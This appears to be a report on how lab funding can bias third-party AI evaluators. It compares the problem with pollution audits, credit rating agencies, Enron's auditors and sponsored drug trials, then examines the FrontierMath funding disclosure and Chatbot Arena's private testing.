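Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a concern. Suppose a model completes 18% of a set of dangerous tasks. That result is reassuring if the evaluator's threshold is 20% and worrying if it is 15%, and both thresholds may be defensible. The risk of favoring the client is greatest when the evaluator sets the threshold after seeing the result. Evaluators also choose how to word their findings, and "we found no evidence of sabotage" may describe the same result as "our tests could not rule out sabotage". If the lab has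 the right to redact the report, the evaluator may also leave out a finding that it expects the lab to remove.

Each of these choices can have an innocent explanation, such as a lack of time or the need to protect secrets, so an outsider could rarely detect the pressure from the published report alone. They would also need the original test plan, the drafts and a record of who asked for changes.

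Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can benefit from alarming findings about what their models can do, because a model that is good at planning or hacking is also an impressive product. Labs can encourage such findings by choosing who gets access and what to feature in system cards. A "favourable" report is therefore whichever one the lab prefers, and dependence could lead an evaluator to exaggerate a model's abilities while playing down weaknesses in its safeguards.

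### Choosing the evaluator instead of changing its mind

Even if evaluators never adjust their findings, a lab can get a favorable result by picking evaluators whose honest opinions suit it. This is called opinion shopping, and the best-known example is in credit ratings. Companies and banks that issue bonds pay rating agencies to assess how safe the bonds are. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former head of the rating agency Moody's, as saying that a bank that disliked the rating on offer could change the deal or try a competing agency.

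In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, every agency gives an unbiased estimate, but published ratings are still too high on average because the issuer sees several ratings and publishes only the best. The issuer gains little from this choice when the asset is simple, because the agencies largely agree, and gains more when the asset is complex and their estimates differ more.

The same thing could happen with AI evaluations, where methods vary and experts often disagree. Suppose a model's true risk score is 50 and that evaluators' estimates scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A lab that consults several evaluators independently and publishes only the lowest score would get these results on average:

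| Evaluators consulted | Average published score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 38.4 |

If the standard deviation were only 2, consulting two evaluators would lower the published score to just 48.9.

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, more competition between agencies makes the problem worse, because the issuer has more ratings to choose from. This suggests that adding more AI evaluators may not by itself make them more independent. More evaluators do give each lab's critics other evaluators to consult, and may keep incumbents from becoming complacent. But as *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* notes, a concentrated market could improve audits by making it harder for a company to replace its auditor with a more lenient one.

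Selection can also happen gradually, through rehiring. Suppose strict evaluators write an adverse report in 60% of borderline cases and lenient ones in 20%, and that labs rehire them at the rates in the earlier example. A strict evaluator keeps its contract 66% of the time and a lenient one 82%. After three rounds, 29% of the strict evaluators would remain, compared with 55% of the lenient ones. If the groups started out equal in size, lenient evaluators would outnumber strict ones by almost two to one, even though no evaluator had changed its standards.

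Bias and selection require different evidence and remedies. Biased evaluators' findings will lean towards the client even in a complete set of reports, whereas selection can make the published reports misleading even if the complete set is accurate on average. A public register of every evaluation a lab commissions, including those it stops early, would expose much of the selection but do little about bias. Funding evaluators from another source could reduce their bias, but the lab could still choose a lenient one unless it also gave up that choice.

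### When reputation is enough

Defenders of the lab-pays model can reply that an evaluator has little to sell apart from its reputation. *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997) makes the full case for this view in accounting. It was written for the American accountants' professional body, which had an obvious interest in the answer. It argues that honest clients want independent auditors, so a firm that compromises itself for one client risks its income from all the others. The six largest firms earned more than $6 billion from audits in 1996, and in 1993 they incurred over $1 billion in legal judgments, settlements and defence costs.

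DeAngelo had earlier treated an auditor's other clients as a bond that it forfeits if it is caught cheating. Her argument implies that large firms should be more independent than small ones. It works less well for AI evaluators. In the example, an adverse report costs the evaluator $1.2 million and the chance of exposure is 5%, so it needs $24 million of other business at risk for the expected loss from exposure to equal that cost. This would take eight more clients as valuable as the first. An evaluator that works for four labs has only three others, worth $9 million. Even if all three would leave after a scandal, the expected loss would be $450,000.

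In a large firm, the unit that writes a report can depend on a client much more than the firm as a whole does, as Accenture's Faculty unit illustrates. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) found that no single client made up as much as 0.2% of the business of any of the five largest American accounting firms, measured by clients' sales. In the local offices that wrote the reports, the average client made up about 8%. Losing a large client would hurt that office most, while a scandal would damage the whole firm. The person who writes the report may therefore feel most of *V* and only a small part of *R*.

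But large clients also pose more risk to an auditor. Reynolds and Francis calculated that a lawsuit over a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would be for more than the annual revenue of any of the five firms. Auditors may therefore have good reason to be strictest with their most valuable clients, and in Reynolds and Francis's data they were. AI evaluators have no comparable history of lawsuits, so for them *R* consists mostly of lost trust.

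Antle and colleagues also noted that, of 610 legal claims against the big audit firms, at most three alleged that selling other services had compromised an audit. Moore and colleagues replied to this kind of argument in 2006 that unconscious bias leaves no written evidence. They are right that a lack of proven cases is weak evidence of independence. But their reply also makes the theory of unconscious bias hard to refute case by case, so the question has to be settled by comparing many reports.

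Economists who modelled rating agencies disagree about how well reputation keeps ratings sound. *Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) found that it does so even when issuers pay, apart from a distortion that arises because buyers of ratings don't have to reveal them. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) found that reputation is enough only if the agency earns enough of its income from work other than rating complex products. Few specialist AI evaluators would meet that condition. Reputation also offers little protection when a lab selects an evaluator whose honest opinion happens to suit it, because the evaluator has done nothing dishonest.

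A firm's attitude to its reputation can also change. The founder of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen once said he wouldn't comply with a client's demand "for all the money in the city of Chicago". Moore and Loewenstein (2004) recount how the firm's internal ethics watchdogs later lost influence to its salesmen. The watchdogs objected to the accounts of the energy company Enron, but senior managers overruled them, even though this put the firm's valuable reputation at risk.

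Concern for reputation is most likely to keep an evaluator from softening a finding when outsiders could discover the change fairly soon, when the evaluator has many clients who value credibility, and when the people who write the report would suffer personally from a scandal. Frontier AI evaluation often lacks the first two conditions. If a model's flaw never causes visible harm, nobody may ever learn that an evaluator missed it or played it down.

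### When labs want bad news, and what their money buys

A lab may also want the evaluator to find faults, because a fault found before release is usually cheaper to fix than one that customers or criminals discover afterwards. For private findings, *p_b* could then be higher than *p_g*, since the lab would rather rehire an evaluator that found something. In that case, depending on the lab for revenue gives the evaluator a reason to be thorough. This is most plausible when the fault is easy to fix and there is still time to fix it, and less plausible when the finding would delay a major release, require expensive safeguards or contradict what the lab has already told the public. Even a lab that wants to hear about a fault may not want others to hear about it.

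Money from labs can also improve the work. DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the market's estimate of the chance that the auditor will both discover a problem and report it. Fees pay for staff, computing power and time, which raise the chance of discovery, though the fees may also lower the chance of reporting. Suppose an unpaid evaluator finds half of a model's serious faults and reports them all, while a paid one finds 80% and reports 85% of those. The public learns of 50% of the faults from the unpaid evaluator and 68% from the paid one. The paid evaluator reveals more faults as long as it reports more than 62.5% of those it finds.

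These figures are also illustrative, and the comparison assumes that only the lab would pay for the extra staff and time. If a donor or a pooled fund provided the same budget, the evaluator could still find 80% of the faults and would have less reason to withhold any of them.

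## What studies of auditors and rating agencies found

Nobody has measured how much a lab's money changes an AI evaluator's report, but researchers have measured the effect of clients' money in older inspection industries. The strongest study is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year randomised experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Most other studies compare clients or auditors that already differed, so other factors could more easily explain their results.

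### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollutants, and report to both the factory and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules required an audit firm to give up a factory after three consecutive years and allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor for a false report.

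Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. These prices suggested that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 factories subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system, which made four changes:

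- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

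Under the last change, auditors earned the same for an accurate reading whether it was high or low, so their pay wasn't contingent in the usual sense.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. In the back-checks, 56% of readings were within the legal limit, compared with about 85% in the auditors' reports. The pattern was especially clear for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys. The table gives the share of particulate readings that fell just inside the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

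| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factories under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Factories under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system seem to have reported figures that looked safe but not suspiciously good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but the remaining gap between 39% and 14% suggests it didn't eliminate them.

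Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the factory was under the new system. The reform therefore changed how existing firms behaved and didn't only attract more honest ones. A stricter comparison of the same firms, which also accounted for the back-checks, found a difference in the same direction, but with far fewer readings it wasn't statistically significant.

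Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. This result is less secure than the one on false reports, because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimated fall. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. They had the strongest reason to improve, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

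The experiment changed more than who paid the auditor, so the 80% figure can't be attributed to payment source alone. Factories also lost their choice of auditor, the average fee nearly doubled, and auditors had their work checked and eventually earned bonuses for accuracy. The sample was too small to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool achieves little if factories can still choose a lenient one, random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements, and an auditor whose work nobody checks can take a higher fee without doing better work.

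The evidence on the separate parts of the new system is limited and not experimental. Reported pollution at factories under that system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began, but did not jump at other factories. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system after a recent back-check there. These findings suggest that checking accuracy and rewarding it each had an effect.

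Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives auditors and the regulator no discretion. According to J-PAL, factories still pay for their audits, but at a fixed cost. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country will also need central or pooled fees. These reforms extend random assignment but do not replicate the experiment, because a rule that applies to everyone leaves no comparison group.

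### When rating agencies started charging issuers

Evidence from credit rating agencies comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays, because the two largest agencies changed who paid them at different times. Investors used to pay for ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies often rated the same bond, with Moody's paid by the issuer and S&P paid by investors.

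*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimated the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer around $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only where its conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

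Higher ratings may still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that issuer-paid ratings became better predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ones. Companies also tended to earn higher profits later where issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic. A company may share more information with an agency it has hired than with an outsider, which could give the agency good reason for optimism. Better information and bias toward the payer could each explain the rise in ratings, so the 1970s evidence shows that the payer can affect a rating but doesn't settle whether the rating gets worse.

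Data from India help to separate these explanations. Since 2010, Indian agencies have had to report what issuers pay them for other services, such as advice on managing risk. *Non-rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (Becker and Baghai, 2018) compared different agencies' ratings of the same issuer between 2010 and 2015. Agencies that had sold the issuer other services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average than agencies that hadn't (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB-). If the agencies had given clients higher ratings because they had learned from this work that the clients were safer, those clients should have defaulted no more often than other companies with the same rating. They defaulted much more often, and the default rate rose with the amount they had paid. The study wasn't randomised, but better information can't easily explain that result.

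Services other than ratings are a large part of rating agencies' business. In 2015, Moody's earned $1.2 billion from its analytics division and $2.3 billion from ratings, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*.

Newer studies have found similar patterns in other markets. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2023), in *Rating Agency Fees*, used the fees paid by cities and other public bodies in Texas, and found that those that paid more than expected got better ratings, after allowing for risk and complexity. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, studied two firms that grade companies on environmental and social performance, which Moody's and S&P had bought. After the purchases, the two firms gave higher grades to companies that were already paying their new owners for credit ratings. The increase was 17% of a standard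 deviation, according to a press release on the study.

Some loans charge the borrower more interest if its credit rating falls, so a downgrade directly costs the rating agency's client money. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower to downgrade these borrowers, particularly their most profitable clients, and that settlements between the large agencies and the US government did not prevent these delays.

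### What happens when investors pay

Xia (2014), in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, compared S&P's ratings of 588 companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them, using data from 1999 to 2011. Egan-Jones was a small agency paid by investors, while S&P was paid by the companies it rated. After Egan-Jones began its coverage, S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk, according to the summary in CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014).

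S&P seems to have reacted only when Egan-Jones gave a lower rating than its own. If it had been copying a well-informed rival, it should have reacted to higher ratings as well. Xia's explanation is that S&P worried more about its reputation once a rival could expose its mistakes. Earlier research found that the growth of Fitch, a third agency paid by issuers, made the incumbents' ratings worse. Who pays an evaluator's competitors may therefore matter more than how many there are. One weakness of Xia's study is that Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, so it could have picked companies whose risks were about to become easier to see.

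Many investors also want generous ratings, which let them hold bonds that are officially safe but pay well. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (2024) found that Egan-Jones gave companies more optimistic and less accurate ratings, and was slower to downgrade them, when more of its clients held their securities. An experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) also found that raters biased their ratings towards the paying investor's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice.

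Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with the three large agencies and found that neither payment model was reliably stricter or more accurate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and at best equally accurate. Issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, so the differences between those two must come from something other than the payment model. If Xia is right, some of S&P's accuracy might be due to Egan-Jones, so comparing the two agencies directly could understate what an investor-paid rival contributes.

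Investor-paid agencies also struggle to earn enough to stay in business. In the model in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019), they produce more accurate ratings but can't take over the market, partly because investors who don't pay for the information also benefit from it.

### Ratings before the 2008 crisis

The most expensive failure of the issuer-pays model involved bonds backed by American mortgages. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated the agencies, reported in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) that agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the subprime mortgage securities that received the top AAA rating in 2006, and 91% of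 those issued in 2007 with the same rating.

The three biggest rating agencies doubled their combined annual revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion, mostly by rating complex financial products. An agency's fee could reach $135,000 for a mortgage-backed security and $750,000 for a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). An S&P analyst complained in an internal email that a new rating model could have been ready months earlier if the staff hadn't needed to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share" (Alt-A loans are a grade safer than subprime).

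The emails are direct evidence of motive, which few studies of conflicts of interest have, but they come from an investigation that was looking for misconduct and need careful reading. In one exchange, a banker at Merrill Lynch appeared to link the fee to the rating. A longer version of the exchange, which the subcommittee received the day before the hearing, included Moody's reply that its analysis was independent of any discussion of fees.

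Levin also described causes that had little to do with who paid. The agencies had almost no data on how the new kinds of mortgage would perform, fraud by borrowers and lenders was widespread, and analysts were overwhelmed with work. An agency paid by investors could have made some of the same errors. But ignorance doesn't explain why S&P and Moody's both adopted stricter models for new mortgage securities and chose not to apply them to the ones they had already rated.

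Opinion shopping probably contributed as well. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had picked the most generous agency. They called this evidence suggestive. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found the same behaviour in ordinary corporate bonds, and a subtler form in which issuers delayed the less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. Investors in that market partly recognised this and demanded higher interest.

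Public authorities can also depend financially on the institutions they inspect. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator, drew 15% of its budget from Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail. That share is also the international benchmark for an accounting firm's dependence on a single client. The regulator logged nearly 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years but didn't consider enforcement action until the bank was losing substantial sums in 2008. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recorded that the regulator's director called the bank a "constituent".

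### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of overstating its profits and hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email about the meeting, fees could reach $100 million a year.

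Enron's fees came to well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. They would have met a rule limiting each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's income, although the partners and the Houston office that handled the account depended on it far more. The case fits the theory that fees make auditors more lenient, especially since managers overruled the internal critics of Enron's accounts. But people know about Enron because the audit failed, and a single failure can't show how Andersen would have treated a client that paid less, or how many well-paying clients it treated strictly.

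Andersen collapsed after its conduct was exposed. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002 of obstructing justice over the destruction of documents, and it stopped auditing public companies soon afterwards. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling their audit clients many other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. It moved responsibility for hiring and paying the auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors, and it required the partner in charge of an audit to rotate off after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen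 of the Securities and Exchange Commission spoke in favour of forcing companies to change audit firms regularly. The Act didn't require this, and companies continued to pay for their own audits.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applied to nearly all public companies at about the same time, so a simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 also captures the effects of the Enron scandal. Foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States provide a better test, because some governments refused to let in inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Clients paid the auditors in both groups, which suggests that outside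 inspection can improve audits without changing who pays. But the countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment.

### Do higher fees predict worse audits?

Since 2001, American companies have had to disclose what they pay their auditors. Researchers soon used these figures to look for signs of compromised audits, but they disagree about what the figures show.

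DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied more than 1,100 financially distressed companies. An auditor who doubts that a company will survive the next year is supposed to say so in a "going-concern" opinion, which clients dread. If higher fees made auditors more lenient, companies that paid more should have received fewer of these warnings. The researchers found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They suggested that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the value of keeping a client happy.

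Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) reached the opposite conclusion using a different measure in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*. Companies that bought more non-audit services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts and made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) reworked this analysis in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* and found that much of the link disappeared once they adjusted for each company's performance.

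In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and hiring the auditor to design financial systems or do internal audit work, two services that Congress had just banned auditors from selling to their audit clients. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work. Companies that paid their auditors more for miscellaneous other services had more corrections.

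The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. A going-concern opinion is a public yes-or-no decision about a company that may soon collapse, and an auditor who wrongly withholds one is likely to end up in court. Auditors have more freedom over adjustments to profits, where a lenient choice is easier to defend. Null results on going-concern opinions are therefore good evidence that fees don't routinely lead auditors to keep quiet about an imminent failure, but weaker evidence about smaller judgements.

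Fees are also hard to interpret because a large fee can mean that the client is valuable to the auditor, that its accounts are complicated or that the auditor did more work. More work should improve the audit, which could offset any harm from the auditor's dependence on the client. Going-concern studies also have few warnings to analyse. In DeFond and colleagues' sample, auditors issued them to fewer than 100 companies.

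### Sponsored trials of drugs and devices

Drug companies normally pay for the trials that test their products. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has pooled comparisons between these trials and independently funded ones. The latest version of its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), covers 75 papers. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence on reported harms was too imprecise to show whether the two groups differed.

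The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias and somewhat better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The rest of the difference could come from decisions that the standard checks don't capture, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. AI evaluators face similar decisions when they agree on the scope of a test and the wording of its results.

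Companies might also sponsor trials of better drugs, so *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug appeared 0.15 standard deviations more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. The gap shrank as new rules required researchers to register trials in advance, which suggests that unpublished trials were a cause and that registration is at least a partial remedy.

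### How far the evidence applies to AI evaluation

Findings have tended to favour the payer in pollution audits, credit ratings and drug trials, so it would be surprising if AI evaluation were immune, but the size of the effect is less certain. An 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat occurred in a market where some auditors apparently didn't take measurements at all, and nobody has produced evidence of that among AI evaluators. Many AI evaluators work for nonprofits and chose the job because they worry about AI. That could make them stricter than commercial auditors, though it wouldn't protect them from unconscious bias or from losing access.

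People in these older industries eventually learn whether a report was right. An engineer can retest the same chimney ten days later, and a bad bond defaults. A second team can similarly rerun some AI evaluations if the lab keeps the same version of the model available. But nobody can rerun a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low, and the absence of a catastrophe would not show whether the judgement was careful.

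Agreed standards make it easier to show that a report is wrong. Researchers could call a pollution audit in Gujarat false because auditors there measured a fixed set of pollutants with standard methods and compared the readings with a legal limit. AI evaluators have no common threshold for a dangerous capability and often no common test. AEF-1 sets conditions for how evaluators work but doesn't define a safe result. Evaluators therefore have more room for the kind of lenient interpretation that researchers found where accounting rules were unclear, and that leniency is harder to prove.

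The small number of labs limits both reform and research. Gujarat had 473 factories and around 40 audit firms, so random assignment was easy and no firm depended on any one factory. With half a dozen labs, an evaluator may wait a long time for another assignment, and each new assignment means learning a lab's systems from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where getting to know a client is expensive.

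Having few clients also limits the data. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Gujarat, where false reports fell from about 29% to 6%, a study would need roughly 37 independent reports in each group. To detect the smaller gap between auditors who imagined working for the company and those who imagined working for an investor (29% and 21%), it would need about 455 in each. The 75 system cards that researchers have mapped cite only about 166 outside evaluations, and these amount to fewer than 166 independent reports because many are by the same evaluators for the same labs. A study might detect a large effect if someone could establish which reports were wrong, but a moderate effect could go unnoticed for years.

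The reassuring results about auditors apply least well to AI evaluators where they depend on legal liability. DeFond and colleagues attributed their null result partly to auditors' fear of lawsuits, and AI evaluators so far have little to fear from the courts. In this respect they resemble the rating agencies before 2008. When a hedge fund sued over a CDO that had collapsed within months of receiving AAA ratings, the court dropped S&P and Moody's from the case. Levin explained that this was because the law didn't allow private lawsuits against them, even for reckless ratings.

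## What has been observed in AI evaluation

No published study has measured whether a lab's money changes what an AI evaluator finds. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a map of the field, only notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when the labs they assess pay them for evaluations or buy other services from them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research into when and how evaluators can be swayed, and suggests building on existing work on auditing and professional judgement.

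The remaining evidence is a handful of cases. They can show that something is possible, such as a lab concealing its funding or a paid evaluator criticising a client, but not what the same evaluator would have written about the same model without the money. The known cases also aren't a fair sample. A hidden contract becomes public when someone complains, and an adverse report often becomes public because the lab allowed it, so we would learn very little from counting cases on each side.

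### FrontierMath

The best-documented case concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that the nonprofit research group Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch announced it in November 2024, when the leading models could solve less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a score of 25.2%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI used this result in its marketing. The same day as the o3 announcement, a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI.

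In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to email about the problems, so most of them assumed that only Epoch would ever run the test. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said Epoch had told some mathematicians, but not all, that a lab was paying, and that it hadn't named the lab.

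According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was holding back for independent tests. Epoch could test any lab's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

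Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 launch. However, the contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so the contract was not the only reason for the secrecy.

The 50 held-back problems were a weaker safeguard than they first seemed. Besiroglu's apology implied that this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it and hadn't yet verified OpenAI's 25% score. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI's agreement not to train its models on the problems was only verbal. Several commenters replied that a lab can benefit from a test without training on it, by running the test on many experimental models and developing whichever ones do best. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI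 could do this with FrontierMath.

None of this shows that Epoch softened a finding, because OpenAI ran the o3 test itself and Epoch had no results of its own to report. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it published a score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's number was wrong, since the released model differed from the one in the demonstration, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. Still, Epoch published a result that was unfavorable to its funder. The funding visibly affected who knew about the arrangement and who could see the test, but not Epoch's own results.

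Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Its funding page now lists its work for labs, including two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026 and model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. The page gives dollar amounts for most donations but not for the lab contracts.

Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was a material client. One LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job adverts to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The only large donation Epoch lists for 2024 is a grant of about $4.1 million. If OpenAI paid the full cost, its share of the two sums combined would be about 9% at the low estimate and 33% at the high one. This calculation is crude, because Epoch had other income and the money may have covered more than one year. The range runs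 from just under accounting's stricter 10% threshold to more than twice the looser 15% one.

### Firms that rank their customers

Companies that publish rankings of AI models may also sell services to the labs they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024), a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, focused on Scale AI, which sells training data to labs and runs leaderboards with secret questions and its own expert judges. Secrecy makes it harder for labs to train on the questions, but also for outsiders to notice if Scale chooses questions that suit its clients. Maini worked with DatologyAI, another data company, so he wasn't a disinterested critic.

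Bansal and Maini argue that evaluators could favor a lab's model without acting in bad faith. If the same experts write a lab's training data and later judge its model, they may prefer that model because it has learned to answer the way they do. To test this, the researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for two data companies. They trained one copy of a small model on 10,000 of GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Claude's, then had GPT-4o and Claude each judge both copies on 805 new questions.

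| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The choice of judge changed the result by almost 12 percentage points. Nobody knows which copy was better, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from each judge. The judges were AI models, and no money was involved. The experiment therefore supports a warning about firms that both train and grade models, but it doesn't measure how much a contract affects rankings.

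On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that the operator had let a few large labs test many versions of a model privately and publish only some of the scores. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In one experiment, training on a limited amount of Arena data improved a model's performance on similar questions by up to 112%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

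The operator, LMArena, replied that the study contained factual errors, that any lab could submit models for private testing, and that it published scores only for models the lab released. It saw nothing unfair in a lab testing several versions and releasing the best.

Whether that answers the criticism depends on which votes count toward the published score. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points above the average. Some of that gain will remain if the published score includes the votes the lab used to choose the version. Counting only new votes removes the gain from picking a lucky version but preserves any from real differences in quality.

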